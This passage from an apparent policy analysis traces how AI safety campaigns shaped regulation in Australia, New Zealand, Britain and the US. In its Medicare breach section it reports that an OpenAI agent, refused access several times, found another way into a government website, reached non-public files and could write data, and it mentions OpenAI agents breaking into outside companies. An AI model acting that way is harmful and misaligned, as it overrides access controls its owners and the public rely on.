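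Better evidence may exist. When a minister receives a letter from hundreds of people, officials usually draft a reply and often a briefing note. Someone could request both under Australia's freedom of information law. A briefing note that recommended an institute and cited the letter would be much stronger evidence than anything now public. Cabinet papers normally stay closed for 20 years.

### The AI Act disappears

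The National AI Plan of 2 December 2025 abandoned the mandatory guardrails in favour of updates to existing laws and more guidance for business, according to Mondaq's *Australia Now Has A National AI Plan. Now What?*. The plan also abandoned the AI Act.

Region (2025) reports that businesses, particularly big technology companies, had raised concerns about the guardrails, and that the Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, had suggested pausing them. Husic, their main supporter in the government, had by then lost his place on the front bench. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese had also rejected an economy-wide AI Act, according to Rintoul's *Anthony Albanese's artificial intelligence pivot to aggressive government regulation*.

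Pressure also came from abroad. In March 2025 an American industry association whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta complained about Australia's proposals in a trade submission to the US government. A month before the election, The Strategist's *As tensions grow, an Australian AI safety institute is a no-brainer* (2025) warned that an AI Act "might face a rocky political path" for this reason, and argued that an institute would carry no such political risk.

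That prediction was right. Both demands went to the same ministers in the same letter, so the quality of the letter can't explain why one succeeded and the other failed. The institute cost about A$7.5 million a year and obliged no company to do anything, and its supporters included Microsoft and the unions. An official of the Australian Council of Trade Unions (ACTU) said at the institute's launch that it could help stop bad-faith uses of AI, according to The Qldr's *National AI safety hub to manage risks, deliver rewards*. The Act would have imposed duties on developers and on many of the businesses that use AI, and these companies had time to object.

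The government's willingness to drop the guardrails also shows how easily a government can abandon a policy that is mainly one minister's project. Labor could drop them without breaking an election promise.

### July 2026: data centres and artists

On 15 July 2026 Albanese announced "Australian Standards for AI", which he planned to legislate in early 2027. Their content was mostly different from that of the lost guardrails, despite the similar name. The Australian Government's *AI in Australia's interests* sets out rules for large data centres, which would have to underwrite their own new power supply, pay all their connection costs and use water efficiently. It also promises artists and journalists control over the use of their work to train AI. A new Office of AI in the prime minister's department would coordinate these measures.

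Other groups had been campaigning on these subjects. Clayton Utz's *From Principles to Power Points* (2026) places the speech in the context of parliamentary inquiries into data centres and disputes over connecting them to the electricity grid. Musicians, writers and media unions had been fighting over copyright, and Albanese called it "theft" to deny artists control of their work. The AI safety letter had asked for none of this, so creators and people worried about power bills are much more likely than its signatories to have caused the July announcement.

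Albanese said in the same speech that the government wouldn't try to legislate for "every possible eventuality or risk", according to Capital Brief's *Mandatory AI standards to hit parliament next year*. Other ministers later announced AI safety priorities, with particular attention to young people (Australian Government). Henry Fraser, a legal academic at the Queensland University of Technology, criticised these as mostly old policies that the government had put off for months or years.

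Husic nonetheless welcomed the July speech as "the start of a shift". The new opposition leader, Angus Taylor, called it "motherhood statements" and complained about more bureaucracy. His party again criticised Labor for a lack of detail without saying which rules it would support.

### What Labor wrote in its platform

Labor adopted its previous platform in August 2023 (Australian Labor Party, *2023 ALP National Platform*, 2023), before the Seoul Declaration. The July 2026 conference was therefore the party's first chance to put an institute into its platform in response to either the declaration or the letter.

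The Australian Labor Party's *2026 ALP National Platform Consultation Draft* (2026) deals with AI in paragraph 35 of its economic chapter. Labor will seek to "capture the economic opportunities and spread the benefits" of AI and quantum computing, "while keeping Australians safe". It will make sure that AI adoption protects workers and communities, and will help people learn new skills.

The wording of that first sentence appears to come from the government's National AI Plan, whose three goals are to capture the opportunity, spread the benefits and keep Australians safe. The draft has the same three phrases in the same order. The plan came out in December 2025, and the party's policy forum met to develop the draft the following March. The drafters didn't use the letter's wording. Paragraph 35 mentions neither frontier models nor the institute, which the government had already announced.

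Labor promised more in a later draft, which de Silva described. It would build "sovereign" Australian AI capability, consider whether the country's workplace tribunal needed an expert panel on AI, and play an active part in managing the transition if AI displaced jobs on a large scale. Unions wanted to go further. The Transport Workers Union, for example, demanded human oversight of "safety-critical" functions and income protection for drivers who lost their jobs to robo-taxis.

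The unions' main success was the Fair AI Taskforce, which Gadens says is meant to give workers and unions a say in how AI affects workplaces. The same set of amendments also dealt with access to AI education and digital skills training, according to Brown in *'That's not true'*.

The case that unions influenced the platform is strong. They had publicly demanded changes to it on AI and jobs, they had delegates at the conference, and the new text gives them seats on the taskforce. There is no sign that the safety campaign changed the platform. The government adopted its demand for an institute, apparently without the party adding it to the platform. Ministers can therefore close or shrink the institute later without contradicting anything members voted for in the AI passages described here.

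That said, the safety campaign may not have needed the platform, because ministers can act without waiting for a party conference.

### The Medicare breach

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. After the site refused it access several times, the agent found another way in, reached non-public files and was able to write data to the server, according to cash.ch's *Australien nimmt KI-Entwickler stärker in die Pflicht*. The agent does not appear to have obtained personal information.

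OpenAI told the Australian government about the breach only in September, in a message to a general inbox that staff checked once a day (The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026)). The breach therefore can't explain the July standards, even though it happened a month earlier, because the ministers who wrote the standards didn't know about it. An evaluator who looked only at the dates of the breach and the speech would wrongly conclude that the breach prompted the standards.

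On 10 November Albanese promised a regulator for frontier AI. Companies would have to:

- keep their models secure throughout development and deployment
- identify and manage serious risks
- allow independent evaluations
- notify the government of incidents rapidly
- publish their safety and security frameworks
- respond to updated rules as the technology changes

Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) stresses that these are proposals. The government hadn't published a bill, a start date or the thresholds that would determine which companies the rules cover.

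The government also released 18 recommendations from a review of the breach and accepted all of them. The reviewers asked the government to consider criminal penalties for the worst regulatory failures, and a new offence for companies that don't take reasonable steps to stop their models from doing harm (Mayger, 2026, *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies*).

Here is how the campaign's requests, as worded in the 2025 scorecard release, compare with what the government had announced by then.

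| The campaign's request | What the government had announced by November 2026 |
|---|---|
| A body that tests frontier models | An institute that monitors and tests them |
| An independent body | An institute inside the industry department |
| Good funding | A$29.8 million over four years |
| Mandatory guardrails in law | Mandatory protections, with a bill expected in early 2027 |
| Rules for high-risk and general-purpose AI | Rules for frontier AI only |
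| Clear liability for developers and deployers | Penalties for frontier companies, with a new offence under consideration |

The promised law is narrower than the AI Act proposed in the letter. An AI Act might have covered a bank that uses an ordinary AI system to refuse loans, but rules for frontier developers would not. But for someone mainly worried about the most dangerous models, the November package is arguably better than the letter's proposals, because it includes a dedicated regulator and compulsory incident reports, neither of which was among the letter's two headline demands.

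### Why the regulator came in November

The evidence that the breach prompted the decision to create the regulator is nearly conclusive. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that Albanese called the incident "completely unacceptable" and said it couldn't be allowed to happen again. Boston 25 News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* describes the regulator as a response to the breach. The rule on rapid notification addresses the specific failure that occurred between June and September.

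The government's earlier statements also suggest that the breach prompted the change. In April it had said that existing laws would remain the foundation of its approach, and in July it was talking mainly about data centres and copyright. It announced compulsory rules for frontier models only after it learned about the breach. Ministers might still have exaggerated the breach's importance, since a foreign company's mistake is a convenient reason to give for a change of mind.

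Other events had made those rules easier to propose. OpenAI's agents had broken into outside companies in July, and in October hundreds of scientists had asked for incident reporting in an international letter. Albanese was also already preparing an AI bill, without which the government might have taken much longer to find time in parliament for a new regulator. The breach probably affected the bill's contents more than the decision to have one.

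The causes of the July standards explain little of the November package. Piper Alderman points out that the announcement left out copyright and training-data transparency, the creators' main concerns. It also contained little on the power and water that data centres use. The unions' demands at the July conference were mostly about work. They had helped make AI a political problem for Labor, and they approved of the package, as ACTU's *Unions strongly welcome PM's AI safety regulator and regulation* shows, but approving of it afterwards doesn't show that they had asked for tests of frontier models.

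The 2025 letter passes the hoop test again, since its signers wanted compulsory rules long before the breach. An alarmed minister could have remembered the idea or asked for suggestions from an adviser who had met Good Ancestors. The list of protections is weak evidence of that influence, because it resembles foreign laws more closely than it resembles the letter. California already required large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and the European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate and secure them and report serious incidents. Officials could have written the Australian list from those two laws.

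The campaign may have contributed less directly, by helping to save the institute. Under the November plan, the institute would carry out the independent evaluations and give the regulator technical advice. If ministers had dropped the institute along with the AI Act in 2025, they would have had to create it and the regulator at the same time, so keeping it made the regulator easier to set up. This account is plausible, but nobody outside the government can confirm that the campaign helped save the institute.

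Another reason for caution is that Good Ancestors made so many requests that some were likely to be met anyway. Its *Australian AI Policy White Paper* asked for an institute and an Act, as well as a stronger voluntary safety standard, an AI summit in Australia and investment in computing power.

The regulator has critics outside the AI companies too. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the government would find people able to test high-risk models and investigate incidents, and how anyone would know they were competent. These are serious questions for an institute with less than A$8 million a year. The government has also kept the full review of the breach secret, which Albanese attributed to national security, so outsiders can't check whether the new rules would have prevented the breach.

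Campaigners can still influence the bill before it reaches parliament, especially the definition of frontier AI and the rules on who may evaluate a model. Getting any of this into Labor's platform will be harder because the party's next national conference is due in 2029, after the federal election due in 2028. A written Labor promise on frontier AI before that election will probably have to be an election commitment, which the campaign tried and failed to get in 2025.

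## New Zealand and the United Kingdom: letters to party leaders and signatures from legislators

Australia's Labor Party was in office when it changed course on AI, so it could announce a regulator without first putting one in its platform. New Zealand's Labour Party was in opposition when experts wrote to its leader, so it could only offer them a promise. British Labour promised binding rules for frontier AI before it came to power in 2024, and campaigners have since been asking individual legislators to help hold it to that promise.

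### New Zealand's letter to two leaders

The centre-right National Party leads New Zealand's governing coalition, and its ministers had settled on a "light-touch" approach to AI well before the letter. They would consider new rules only "to unlock innovation or address acute risks", according to a statement quoted in the NZ Herald. In July 2025 the business ministry, MBIE, published *New Zealand's strategy for artificial intelligence*, which was mainly about getting businesses to use the technology. It cites a Microsoft estimate that generative AI could add NZ$76 billion to the economy by 2038.

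On 1 September 2025, more than 20 AI experts published an open letter to New Zealand's prime minister, Christopher Luxon, and the leader of the opposition, Chris Hipkins, according to IDM's *NZ Experts Demand Urgent AI Regulation*. They asked for a bipartisan effort to write AI regulation based on risk management, and for a national AI oversight body. The letter was written by Andrew Lensen, an AI lecturer at Victoria University of Wellington; Chris McGavin, his co-director at the firm LensenMcGavin AI; and Cassandra Mudgway, a law lecturer at the University of Canterbury.

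Under risk-based regulation, the rules get stricter as the potential for harm grows. McGavin's example, in Science Media Centre's *AI experts call for more regulation*, was that a spell checker would face few requirements compared with a facial recognition tool. He pointed to the European Union's AI Act and to Australia's proposed mandatory guardrails as models. (Australia dropped the guardrails three months later.)

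The signers didn't agree on everything. McGavin was open to either a separate AI Act or changes to existing laws. Ali Knott, an AI professor who signed, thought New Zealand didn't need its own act to govern how multinational companies develop AI. He wanted the oversight body partly because New Zealand has no AI safety institute and so misses some of the international discussions these institutes hold.

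Of the authors and signers who spoke to the Science Media Centre, Knott came closest to discussing frontier AI. Most of them talked about deepfakes, fraud, biased decisions and harm to Māori. So a party could have met both the letter's demands without promising anything about testing the most powerful models.

More than 500 people had signed the letter by early November 2025, according to The Spinoff's *Politicians are happy to use AI. Are they willing to regulate it?* (2025), and more than 800 by the following February, according to The Spinoff's *You can trace NZ's lack of AI regulation* (2026). The later signatories were not all experts. Anyone could add their name through an online form, *Endorsement of NZ's AI Experts Call for Bipartisan AI Regulation*, which did not require an email address. A party adviser would have good reason to give more weight to the original 20 or so signatories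 than to the later ones.

The Greens' co-leaders, Chlöe Swarbrick and Marama Davidson, had signed by November. In May 2026, McGavin, Lensen and Mudgway wrote that of the parties they had contacted, only the Greens had signed and offered to take part in cross-party work. A bipartisan effort was impossible for the time being because neither of the two leaders named on the letter had agreed to one.

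### What the parties promised for the 2026 election

Three months before the election, there was little AI policy to compare. The Greens had called for a one-year moratorium on new consents for data centres. The Spinoff's *If AI is about to upend everything, where's all the AI policy?* (2026) found on 5 August that no other party had released an AI policy. Labour said one was on its way, and National said it would have more to say during the campaign. ACT, the libertarian party in the coalition, would not say whether it would have one.

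Labour published its policy on 9 September. It promised an Office of AI in the prime minister's department, a senior minister responsible for AI, and an online safety regulator whose role would go beyond enforcing a social media ban for under-16s, according to FutureFive's *Labour promises to set up AI regulator, copyright rules if elected* (2026). Artists would have a say in how AI companies use their work and be paid for its use. Data centres would have to secure their own renewable power, pay for their own grid connections and use water efficiently.

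Labour's promise of an Office of AI is specific enough to check later, but other parts of the policy are much vaguer. Labour would "identify gaps" in the law and "look at how to strengthen" the country's control over its data, and it "could look to" make the online safety regulator independent. The technology spokesperson, Reuben Davidson, couldn't say what the policy would cost and called it an action plan. The office would use existing resources, which makes it easy to promise but doesn't suggest a large staff.

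The Greens followed in October. The Otago Daily Times reported that they would ban fully automated decisions in public services on anything that could make a substantive difference to people's lives. They also wanted explicit consent before data is used to train AI, environmental assessments for the largest data centres, and a say for workers when employers adopt AI. Swarbrick said nothing about the technology was inevitable, including "the claims of existential destruction by tech billionaires". The Greens, the only party to sign the experts' letter, were therefore openly sceptical of the risk that worries many AI safety campaigners most.

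The Opportunity Party, a centrist party with no seats in the old parliament, gave only an outline in its answers to Science Media Centre's *2026 Election Q&A* (2026), supporting a "robust flexible regulatory framework" covering privacy, copyright, cybersecurity and control over data. New Zealand First, the nationalist party in the coalition, wanted public agencies to store citizens' personal information on servers in New Zealand. National didn't reply by the deadline, and ACT declined to take part.

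ACT's leader, David Seymour, did explain his position in a radio interview. He recalled hearing at engineering school that machine intelligence might one day reproduce itself and cause harm that people couldn't control. But he thought New Zealand couldn't realistically influence how the world regulates AI, and said its best option was "to be a fast follower" of other countries, according to an analysis in the Otago Daily Times. Seymour had responded to the launch of Labour's policy by saying that AI was already regulated, but in the later interview he said that "somebody in government" should be in charge of AI policy, which the analysis presented as nearly an endorsement of Labour's office.

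| What the letter or its signers wanted | Labour's policy | Closest position elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| A bipartisan effort | No cross-party process announced | The Greens signed and offered to take part |
| Regulation based on risk | Find gaps in the law and fill them | Opportunity's flexible framework |
| A national oversight body | An Office of AI, and a wider online safety regulator | Seymour's "somebody in government" |
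| Action on deepfakes | A ban on deepfake pornography made without consent | An ACT MP's bill to make such deepfakes a crime |
| Protection for Māori data and interests | Work with Māori tribes on how data is collected and owned | The Greens' support for Māori control of data |

The third row is the nearest match, but the Office of AI would not quite provide oversight. It would coordinate policy and develop standards from inside the government, and an office that reports to the prime minister is badly placed to criticise how the prime minister's own departments use AI. An independent online safety regulator could criticise those departments if its remit covered them, but Labour had not committed to making the regulator independent. None of the policies described here includes an AI safety institute or tests of frontier models.

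The table also shows that whether a party signed was a poor guide to what it would promise. Labour hadn't signed by May but later offered something close to one of the letter's two demands. The Greens signed, but the policy they published in October was largely about automated decisions, data, workers and the environment.

### Where Labour's policy came from

The letter passes the hoop test, since it reached Hipkins a year before he announced the policy. But Australia is a much more likely influence. Labour published its policy eight weeks after Anthony Albanese announced his July standards, and both include an Office of AI, data centre rules and protection for artists. Labour's title, *AI in New Zealand's Interests*, is also nearly the same as that of the Australian government's document, *AI in Australia's interests*.

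Hipkins said he made no apologies for the similarities, and argued that matching Australia's rules would help businesses and artists who work in both countries. In process-tracing terms, the shared title and his explanation come close to smoking-gun evidence that the policy took its structure from Australia.

The letter campaign may still have helped Labour notice the Australian model. Lensen told The Spinoff in August that a New Zealand Office of AI was an "obvious" move and "an easy win that doesn't cost a lot", and that the country could copy what its partners had done. Labour followed the Australian model five weeks later. But an opposition party looking for an AI policy in August 2026 would very likely have noticed the Australian prime minister's recent announcement without an academic's help.

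A few of Labour's promises are unlikely to have come from Australia. Its commitment to work with iwi and hapū (Māori tribes and the smaller kin groups within them) on data is close to what the people who wrote and signed the letter had said about Māori interests. Labour could equally have got the idea from its own Māori members or from groups that have worked on Māori data for years. Davidson said he had learned what he knew about copyright from talking with creative communities, and the online safety regulator came from National's plan for the social media ban.

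Public worry is another possible cause. McGavin and colleagues cite figures showing that 81% of New Zealanders believed AI regulation was necessary and only 34% were willing to trust AI. This could explain why Labour thought the subject worth a launch event. It doesn't explain the timing very well, because the public already distrusted AI when the experts wrote to Hipkins in 2025, and he took no visible action for a year. The approaching election explains the timing better, since parties that want to govern have to publish policies.

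The evidence suggests that Labour would probably have promised an Office of AI without the letter, though the letter might have influenced some of the details. Emails between its authors and Davidson's office could show how much influence it had, but New Zealand's Official Information Act covers ministers and public agencies, not opposition parties, so someone would have to volunteer them.

### The election and the coalition talks

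New Zealanders voted on 7 November 2026, and officials declared the final result on 27 November. Labour won more of the party vote than National (29.88% to 28.35%) but fewer seats, according to Te Ao Māori News' *Final election result lands as special votes counted* (2026).

| Party | Seats |
|---|---|
| National | 40 |
| Labour | 36 |
| Greens | 17 |
| ACT | 13 |
| New Zealand First | 12 |
| Opportunity | 7 |
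| Te Pāti Māori | 5 |

A majority is 66 of the 130 seats. National and its two partners have 65, so Luxon needs one more party. Te Ao Māori News counts Opportunity with the left, which makes the result look like a 65–65 tie. AP's *Deadlocked Final Result In New Zealand's Election* (2026) treats Opportunity as unaligned and reports that Hipkins appeared to concede because he would be one seat short even with its support.

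The party with the most detailed AI policy will probably stay in opposition, where it can't set up an Office of AI. No coalition agreement was available when Chapman (2026) reviewed the talks on 1 December in *Untangling the spider's web of coalition negotiations*. According to Yeni Şafak's *New Zealand coalition loses majority in final election count*, Opportunity's non-negotiable demands concern climate change, the cost of living and cleaning up politics, but not AI.

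Some AI policy could still get into a coalition agreement, because the possible partners' positions overlap. Opportunity and New Zealand First both want more control over where New Zealanders' data goes, and Seymour wants someone in charge of AI policy. None of the three would object to an AI minister whose job included protecting data, and National would give up very little by agreeing to one. But Chapman notes that National's manifesto was the foundation for both of its coalition agreements in 2023. If Luxon can achieve that again, he has no obvious reason to add regulation that his party has resisted for years.

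### What British Labour had already promised

British Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". This pledge is checkable and clearly about frontier AI, unlike anything in the New Zealand policies. But it has no deadline and doesn't say what the companies would have to do.

The party weakened it almost at once. In the King's Speech of July 2024, which sets out a new government's plans for parliament, ministers said only that they would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for the most powerful models, and they listed no AI bill. The government's September 2026 update on its AI work did not list one either.

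Unlike the New Zealanders, British campaigners already have a written pledge from a party with a large majority, and they want that party to pass the law it promised.

### Briefing legislators one at a time

ControlAI is a non-profit that wants governments to prevent the development of superintelligence. It began briefing British legislators in September 2024, two months after the election, so its briefings can't have led to the manifesto promise. Its staff started with no contacts in parliament and wrote to as many members as they could.

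ControlAI usually sends two staff to each meeting. They explain the risk of extinction from superintelligence and ask the legislator to support a three-paragraph statement. Its signers note that Nobel laureates, scientists and AI company chiefs have called this risk a global priority. They say that specialised AI is useful but that superintelligence would compromise national and global security. They add that Britain can get the benefits and reduce the risks if the government keeps its promise of binding rules for the most powerful systems.

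A Labour MP can sign the statement's last paragraph without contradicting the party's manifesto, and a Conservative can sign it to remind Labour of a broken promise. The first paragraph met more resistance because it used the word "extinction". García Martínez writes in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that staffers and MPs who saw an early version said nobody would sign a statement containing that word. ControlAI kept it, and over 100 legislators had signed by February 2026.

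García Martínez, who gave most of the briefings, says the first ten supporters were the hardest to get because early signers had no colleagues' names to reassure them. After 40 or 50, supporters began introducing her to others. She found that a legislator's party made less difference to a meeting than their background, such as a degree in computer science or a child who works in technology. One member interrupted her to ask what they could do about the problem, and she has since tried to raise practical next steps much earlier.

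By 5 May 2026 the statement had 125 signatories from more than 160 meetings, according to an evaluation that lgonza and a co-author posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. They report that 48.5% of politicians who had not been supporters before a meeting later signed. That rate would give about 78 signatures from 160 meetings, so unless some meetings produced several signatures, dozens of signers probably signed another way, such as by email.

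ControlAI also gives the public a tool for writing to politicians. British subscribers have sent over 10,000 emails, which led to about five to ten signatures, according to the evaluation. That is at least 1,000 emails per signature, compared with about two meetings per signature. The emails may have had other effects, since García Martínez says they made MPs more willing to engage.

### Comparing ControlAI with eight other campaigns

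The evaluation compares ControlAI's speed in recruiting legislators with that of eight other British campaigns, including Zero Hour and the People's Pledge. It concludes that ControlAI's speed was "at or near the top" and that it had fewer resources and advantages than any comparable campaign. ControlAI's issue was certainly newer. Parliament had already declared a climate emergency when Zero Hour began, but hardly any legislators in the world had signed a statement on extinction from AI when ControlAI began.

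The writers aren't independent of ControlAI. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that some ControlAI staff founded and that works with ControlAI. ControlAI also supplied much of the data and could comment on the draft. To their credit, the writers disclose all this and published their figures for others to criticise.

Those figures look less impressive when only MPs are counted. Of the 125 signatories, 32 sit in the Scottish, Welsh or Northern Irish legislatures, which have no vote on a UK-wide AI law. The other 93 are split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, so about 47 are MPs. The table uses the evaluation's numbers for the four campaigns that asked MPs to support a particular demand.

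| Campaign | Legislators per year | MPs per year | MPs per year for each parliamentary staff member |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 94 | about 35 | about 12 |
| Zero Hour | 45 | 35 | 17 to 35 |
| People's Pledge | 87 | 87 | 17 to 29 |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask | 118 | 118 | 6 to 12 |

ControlAI recruited legislators overall about twice as fast as Zero Hour, but the two recruited MPs at about the same rate, and Zero Hour had fewer staff working on parliament (though it also had volunteers). The People's Pledge signed up MPs more than twice as fast as either, but its directors had good political connections and a sympathetic press. ControlAI started with neither, so its result is still respectable.

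The evaluation gives ControlAI's campaign as 16 months long, starting in December 2024. García Martínez says she began asking for support in September 2024, which would make the campaign about 20 months long and lower the rate from 94 legislators a year to 75.

Recruitment doesn't seem to be speeding up, either, although García Martínez wrote in early 2026 that the message was spreading "faster and faster". In an impact report to the end of January 2026, Andrea (2026), who works at ControlAI, puts the total at more than 110. If so, the campaign added at most 15 names in the next three months, or about five a month, down from an average of nearly eight. The team may have been busy with follow-up meetings and the amendment it was helping to write.

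We can learn very little from some of the other comparisons. The evaluation compares ControlAI's signatories with 1,152 local councillors who signed a pledge on Palestine and 223,737 voters who made a pledge to Greenpeace, but persuading a voter on a doorstep differs from persuading a member of parliament. It uses well-known and fairly successful campaigns, which makes the test harder for ControlAI but can't show how a typical campaign performs.

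The evaluation also goes beyond its evidence when it calls further funding for ControlAI "among the most cost-effective interventions" for people worried about extinction. It counts staff but gives no budgets, and it measures success by signatures. The Big Ask's supporters got the Climate Change Act, but nobody has yet shown that ControlAI's signatures have made a law on frontier AI more likely.

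### Debates and an amendment

The signatures have led to some activity in parliament. In January 2026 the House of Lords held two debates in which members raised the threat from superintelligence, one of them specifically about an international moratorium. Peers repeatedly asked ministers whether the government would consider a prohibition. ControlAI says its work led to both debates, which is believable because almost nobody else had been briefing peers on the subject. But García Martínez also credits the spread of sexual deepfakes and the visible pace of AI development with making politicians more interested.

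The ControlAI statement that 125 legislators signed calls for binding regulation, but not for a prohibition on superintelligence. ControlAI argued for a prohibition in later conversations. Some signers now support one publicly, but it would be wrong to tell a minister that all 125 do.

On 18 March 2026, a cross-party group of MPs proposed an amendment to a government cybersecurity bill. The amendment would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency, such as one likely to disrupt critical infrastructure on a large scale. The minister would also have to report on possible causes of such emergencies, including the development of superintelligence. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP and ControlAI supporter, drafted the amendment with the organisation's input. Eleven MPs co-sponsored it, from Labour's John McDonnell on the left to the Conservative Desmond Swayne on the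 right.

This amendment is the best evidence that ControlAI influenced any written text. It has a named author and a known contribution, and it probably wouldn't exist without the campaign. But it's a backbench proposal that the House of Commons had not considered by early May, and amendments the government opposes rarely survive when the governing party has a large majority. Labour won a majority of more than 170 in 2024, which the MPs who support ControlAI's campaign couldn't overturn by voting together, even if all of them were Labour.

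A private member's bill on superintelligence faces the same difficulty. Any backbencher can introduce one, but the government controls most of parliament's time, as Zero Hour found. Although such a bill can get ministers to state a position in public, it would almost certainly need their help to become law.

ControlAI has met ministers far less often than the AI industry has. According to the evaluation's count of official disclosures, ministers held at least 530 AI-related meetings with the industry and its supporters between late 2024 and the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. Ministers in the technology department, which would normally write an AI bill, held 314 of the industry meetings and none with ControlAI. Ministers would meet large employers whatever those employers thought of regulation, so the figures don't prove that lobbying stopped the bill. But they suggest that ministers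 hear the case against it more often than the case for it.

### A letter to leaders or a group of supporters

A letter to party leaders takes little work. Three people wrote New Zealand's, and within nine months they could report which parties had agreed to sign. It also went to people who could change a party's policy, which most backbenchers can't. But a leader can ignore a letter without consequences, and silence is hard to interpret. In May, the three couldn't tell whether Labour had rejected their ideas or hadn't yet addressed AI.

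ControlAI's method takes far more work than a letter, with about three staff working to persuade British legislators for well over a year. But it gives the group supporters inside several parties who can ask questions, propose amendments and introduce their colleagues to the group. Unlike a letter, these supporters can also keep raising the subject after newspapers stop covering it.

Such a group can shrink quickly. The Conservative Environment Network, another of the eight campaigns, had more than 130 MPs at its peak and 49 after the party's defeat in 2024. ControlAI is better protected because its supporters come from several parties and peers don't face elections. But peers can't threaten the party leadership with the loss of a seat. Voters also can't use the lgonza evaluation's total of 125 to decide which candidates to support, as they might with the grades that the AI Safety Voter Alliance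 plans to publish.

Letters to party leaders and signatures from legislators would work better together. New Zealand's experts could approach MPs individually, starting with Labour's Davidson and with ACT, whose leader has said he learned about the loss of control over AI as a student. An MP who likes the idea can argue for it when the party next writes its policy.

ControlAI could write to every British party leader and ask what their next manifesto will say about AI. The next general election is due by August 2029, and the bargaining over Labour's text will start well before then. The MPs who have signed would be useful allies. They should ask for a better sentence than the one in the 2024 manifesto, such as "We will introduce a bill on frontier AI in our first year in office". If a promise has no date, a government can postpone it for an entire parliament and still say it intends to keep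 it.

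## The United States: voter guides, campaign money and party platforms

Because the November 2026 midterms fell between national platforms, American campaigners could hope to influence only candidates and state parties.

The 2024 party platforms treated AI largely as a dispute over Joe Biden's record. The Republicans promised to repeal his executive order, which required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. They also supported AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing". The Democrats, who had drafted their platform while Biden was still their candidate, defended his record. Donald Trump repealed the order on his first day back in office.

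### What state parties wrote in 2026

State parties also hold conventions in midterm years, and at least four took up AI or data centres in 2026.

| State party | Type of text | What it says |
|---|---|---|
| Montana Republicans | Platform | Developers may build data centres that don't use too much of the state's limited natural resources |
| Montana Democrats | Platform | A two-year moratorium on large data centres, and a ban on police cameras that use AI to record licence plates |
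| Texas Republicans | Draft list of priorities for the legislature | "Regulate AI", with local control over data centres |
| Washington State Democrats | Non-binding resolution | Opposition to new data centres |

The Montana Democrats' moratorium is the firmest of these commitments, and party members argued for it themselves. Yellowstone Public Radio's *Montana Democratic Party gathers to vote on party platforms* (2026) quotes a member of a county Democratic women's group who wanted time for research and public input. A college Democrat sponsored the ban on cameras because he worried about surveillance and cybersecurity.

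It is harder to find out who influenced the Republicans. The Montana party closed its platform debates and votes to the press, according to Montana Public Radio's *Data centers and party loyalty dominate Montana GOP convention* (2026). In Texas, the AI item was the last of 15 draft priorities. Schneider's *Texas Republicans press for local control over spread of AI data centers* (2026) reported that it seemed to have strong support from rural delegates but might conflict with the priorities of the state's Republican governor, Greg Abbott. Abbott was still welcoming data centres at the time and didn't restrict them until August.

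In Washington State, delegates passed their resolution by 578 votes to 178. Opponents agreed that AI posed real risks but called data centres the "wrong target", according to The Spokesman-Review's *Washington Democrats condemn increased U.S.-Israeli military cooperation, data centers during state convention*. One man pointed out that people in Washington would still use AI if the data centre were in another state. A safety campaigner could make the same objection, since a statewide ban on data centres would not require anyone to test a frontier model.

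"Pacing the Frontier" and OpenAI's disclosure that its agents had broken into outside companies both came in July, so neither can have influenced the Montana and Texas conventions, which took place in June. The Humans First letter came out in May, early enough for delegates to have read it, but it asked for tests and government approval of frontier models, which none of the measures in the table asks for.

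### Guides, traffic lights and trackers

In late August 2024, the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, DC, looked for statements about AI on the campaign websites of the presidential and vice-presidential candidates, senators in battleground states and candidates for open Senate seats. Its *Campaign AI Scorecard* gave a red light to candidates whose websites had no clear statement on AI policy. The group said it neither approved nor disapproved of anyone's position, so a candidate whose website clearly promised to abolish every AI rule could avoid a red light.

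This design avoids the main problem with silence described in the section on building scorecards, because it measures silence. But the group also encouraged voters to ask candidates with red lights what they would do "to require safe AI". That question assumes candidates should require safe AI, so the exercise was less neutral than its marking rule.

The Center for Humane Technology's 2026 guide uses the same three colours, but voters apply them to the candidates' answers. Green means that a candidate understands the problem, has workable solutions and puts the public interest first. Yellow means that a candidate knows about the problem but may not know how to solve it. Red means that a candidate dismisses the problem, and the guide suggests that such candidates may be repeating the industry's arguments. The guide has no separate colour for a candidate who honestly thinks the risks are small.

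The guide's five questions cover data centres and local communities, regulation in general, job losses, companies' responsibility for harmful products, and children's use of chatbots. A candidate could score green on all five without mentioning independent tests of frontier models. The guide is better suited to a town meeting than to changing a party platform. It sensibly warns that a candidate for mayor may know less about federal rules than a candidate for the Senate.

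Neither group appears to have measured whether its work changed a vote or a candidate's position. The Center for AI Policy could fairly easily have checked the same websites again in October 2024 and counted how many candidates had added a statement. To tell whether its ratings were the reason, it would also have needed to compare those candidates with ones it hadn't rated, because others were pressing candidates to talk about AI too.

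For NOTUS's *I tried to document how every member of Congress feels about AI*, a reporter used public statements to sort 256 members by their general attitude to AI, and emailed members to ask whether they agreed. Ten gave interviews and 38 sent statements, and the reporter then adjusted the categories. The article calls the method "inherently subjective". These numbers suggest that few politicians reply to such enquiries, even when a news outlet is about to publish a label for them.

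Molly White's Tech Influence Watch tracks money instead of opinions, showing what super PACs focused on crypto and AI spent on each federal race. White's *Election results* lists $512,385 in support for Josh Gottheimer, the Democratic congressman who endorsed "Pacing the Frontier". That figure doesn't show whether the money came from people who wanted AI regulation, people who opposed it or the crypto industry. To find out, a voter would need to look up the committees behind it and what each of them wanted.

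### Two networks with opposite aims

Although a super PAC can spend without limit, it can't give money to a candidate or coordinate its advertising with the campaign. It has to report its donors to the Federal Election Commission, but related non-profits can run advertisements about issues without naming their own donors.

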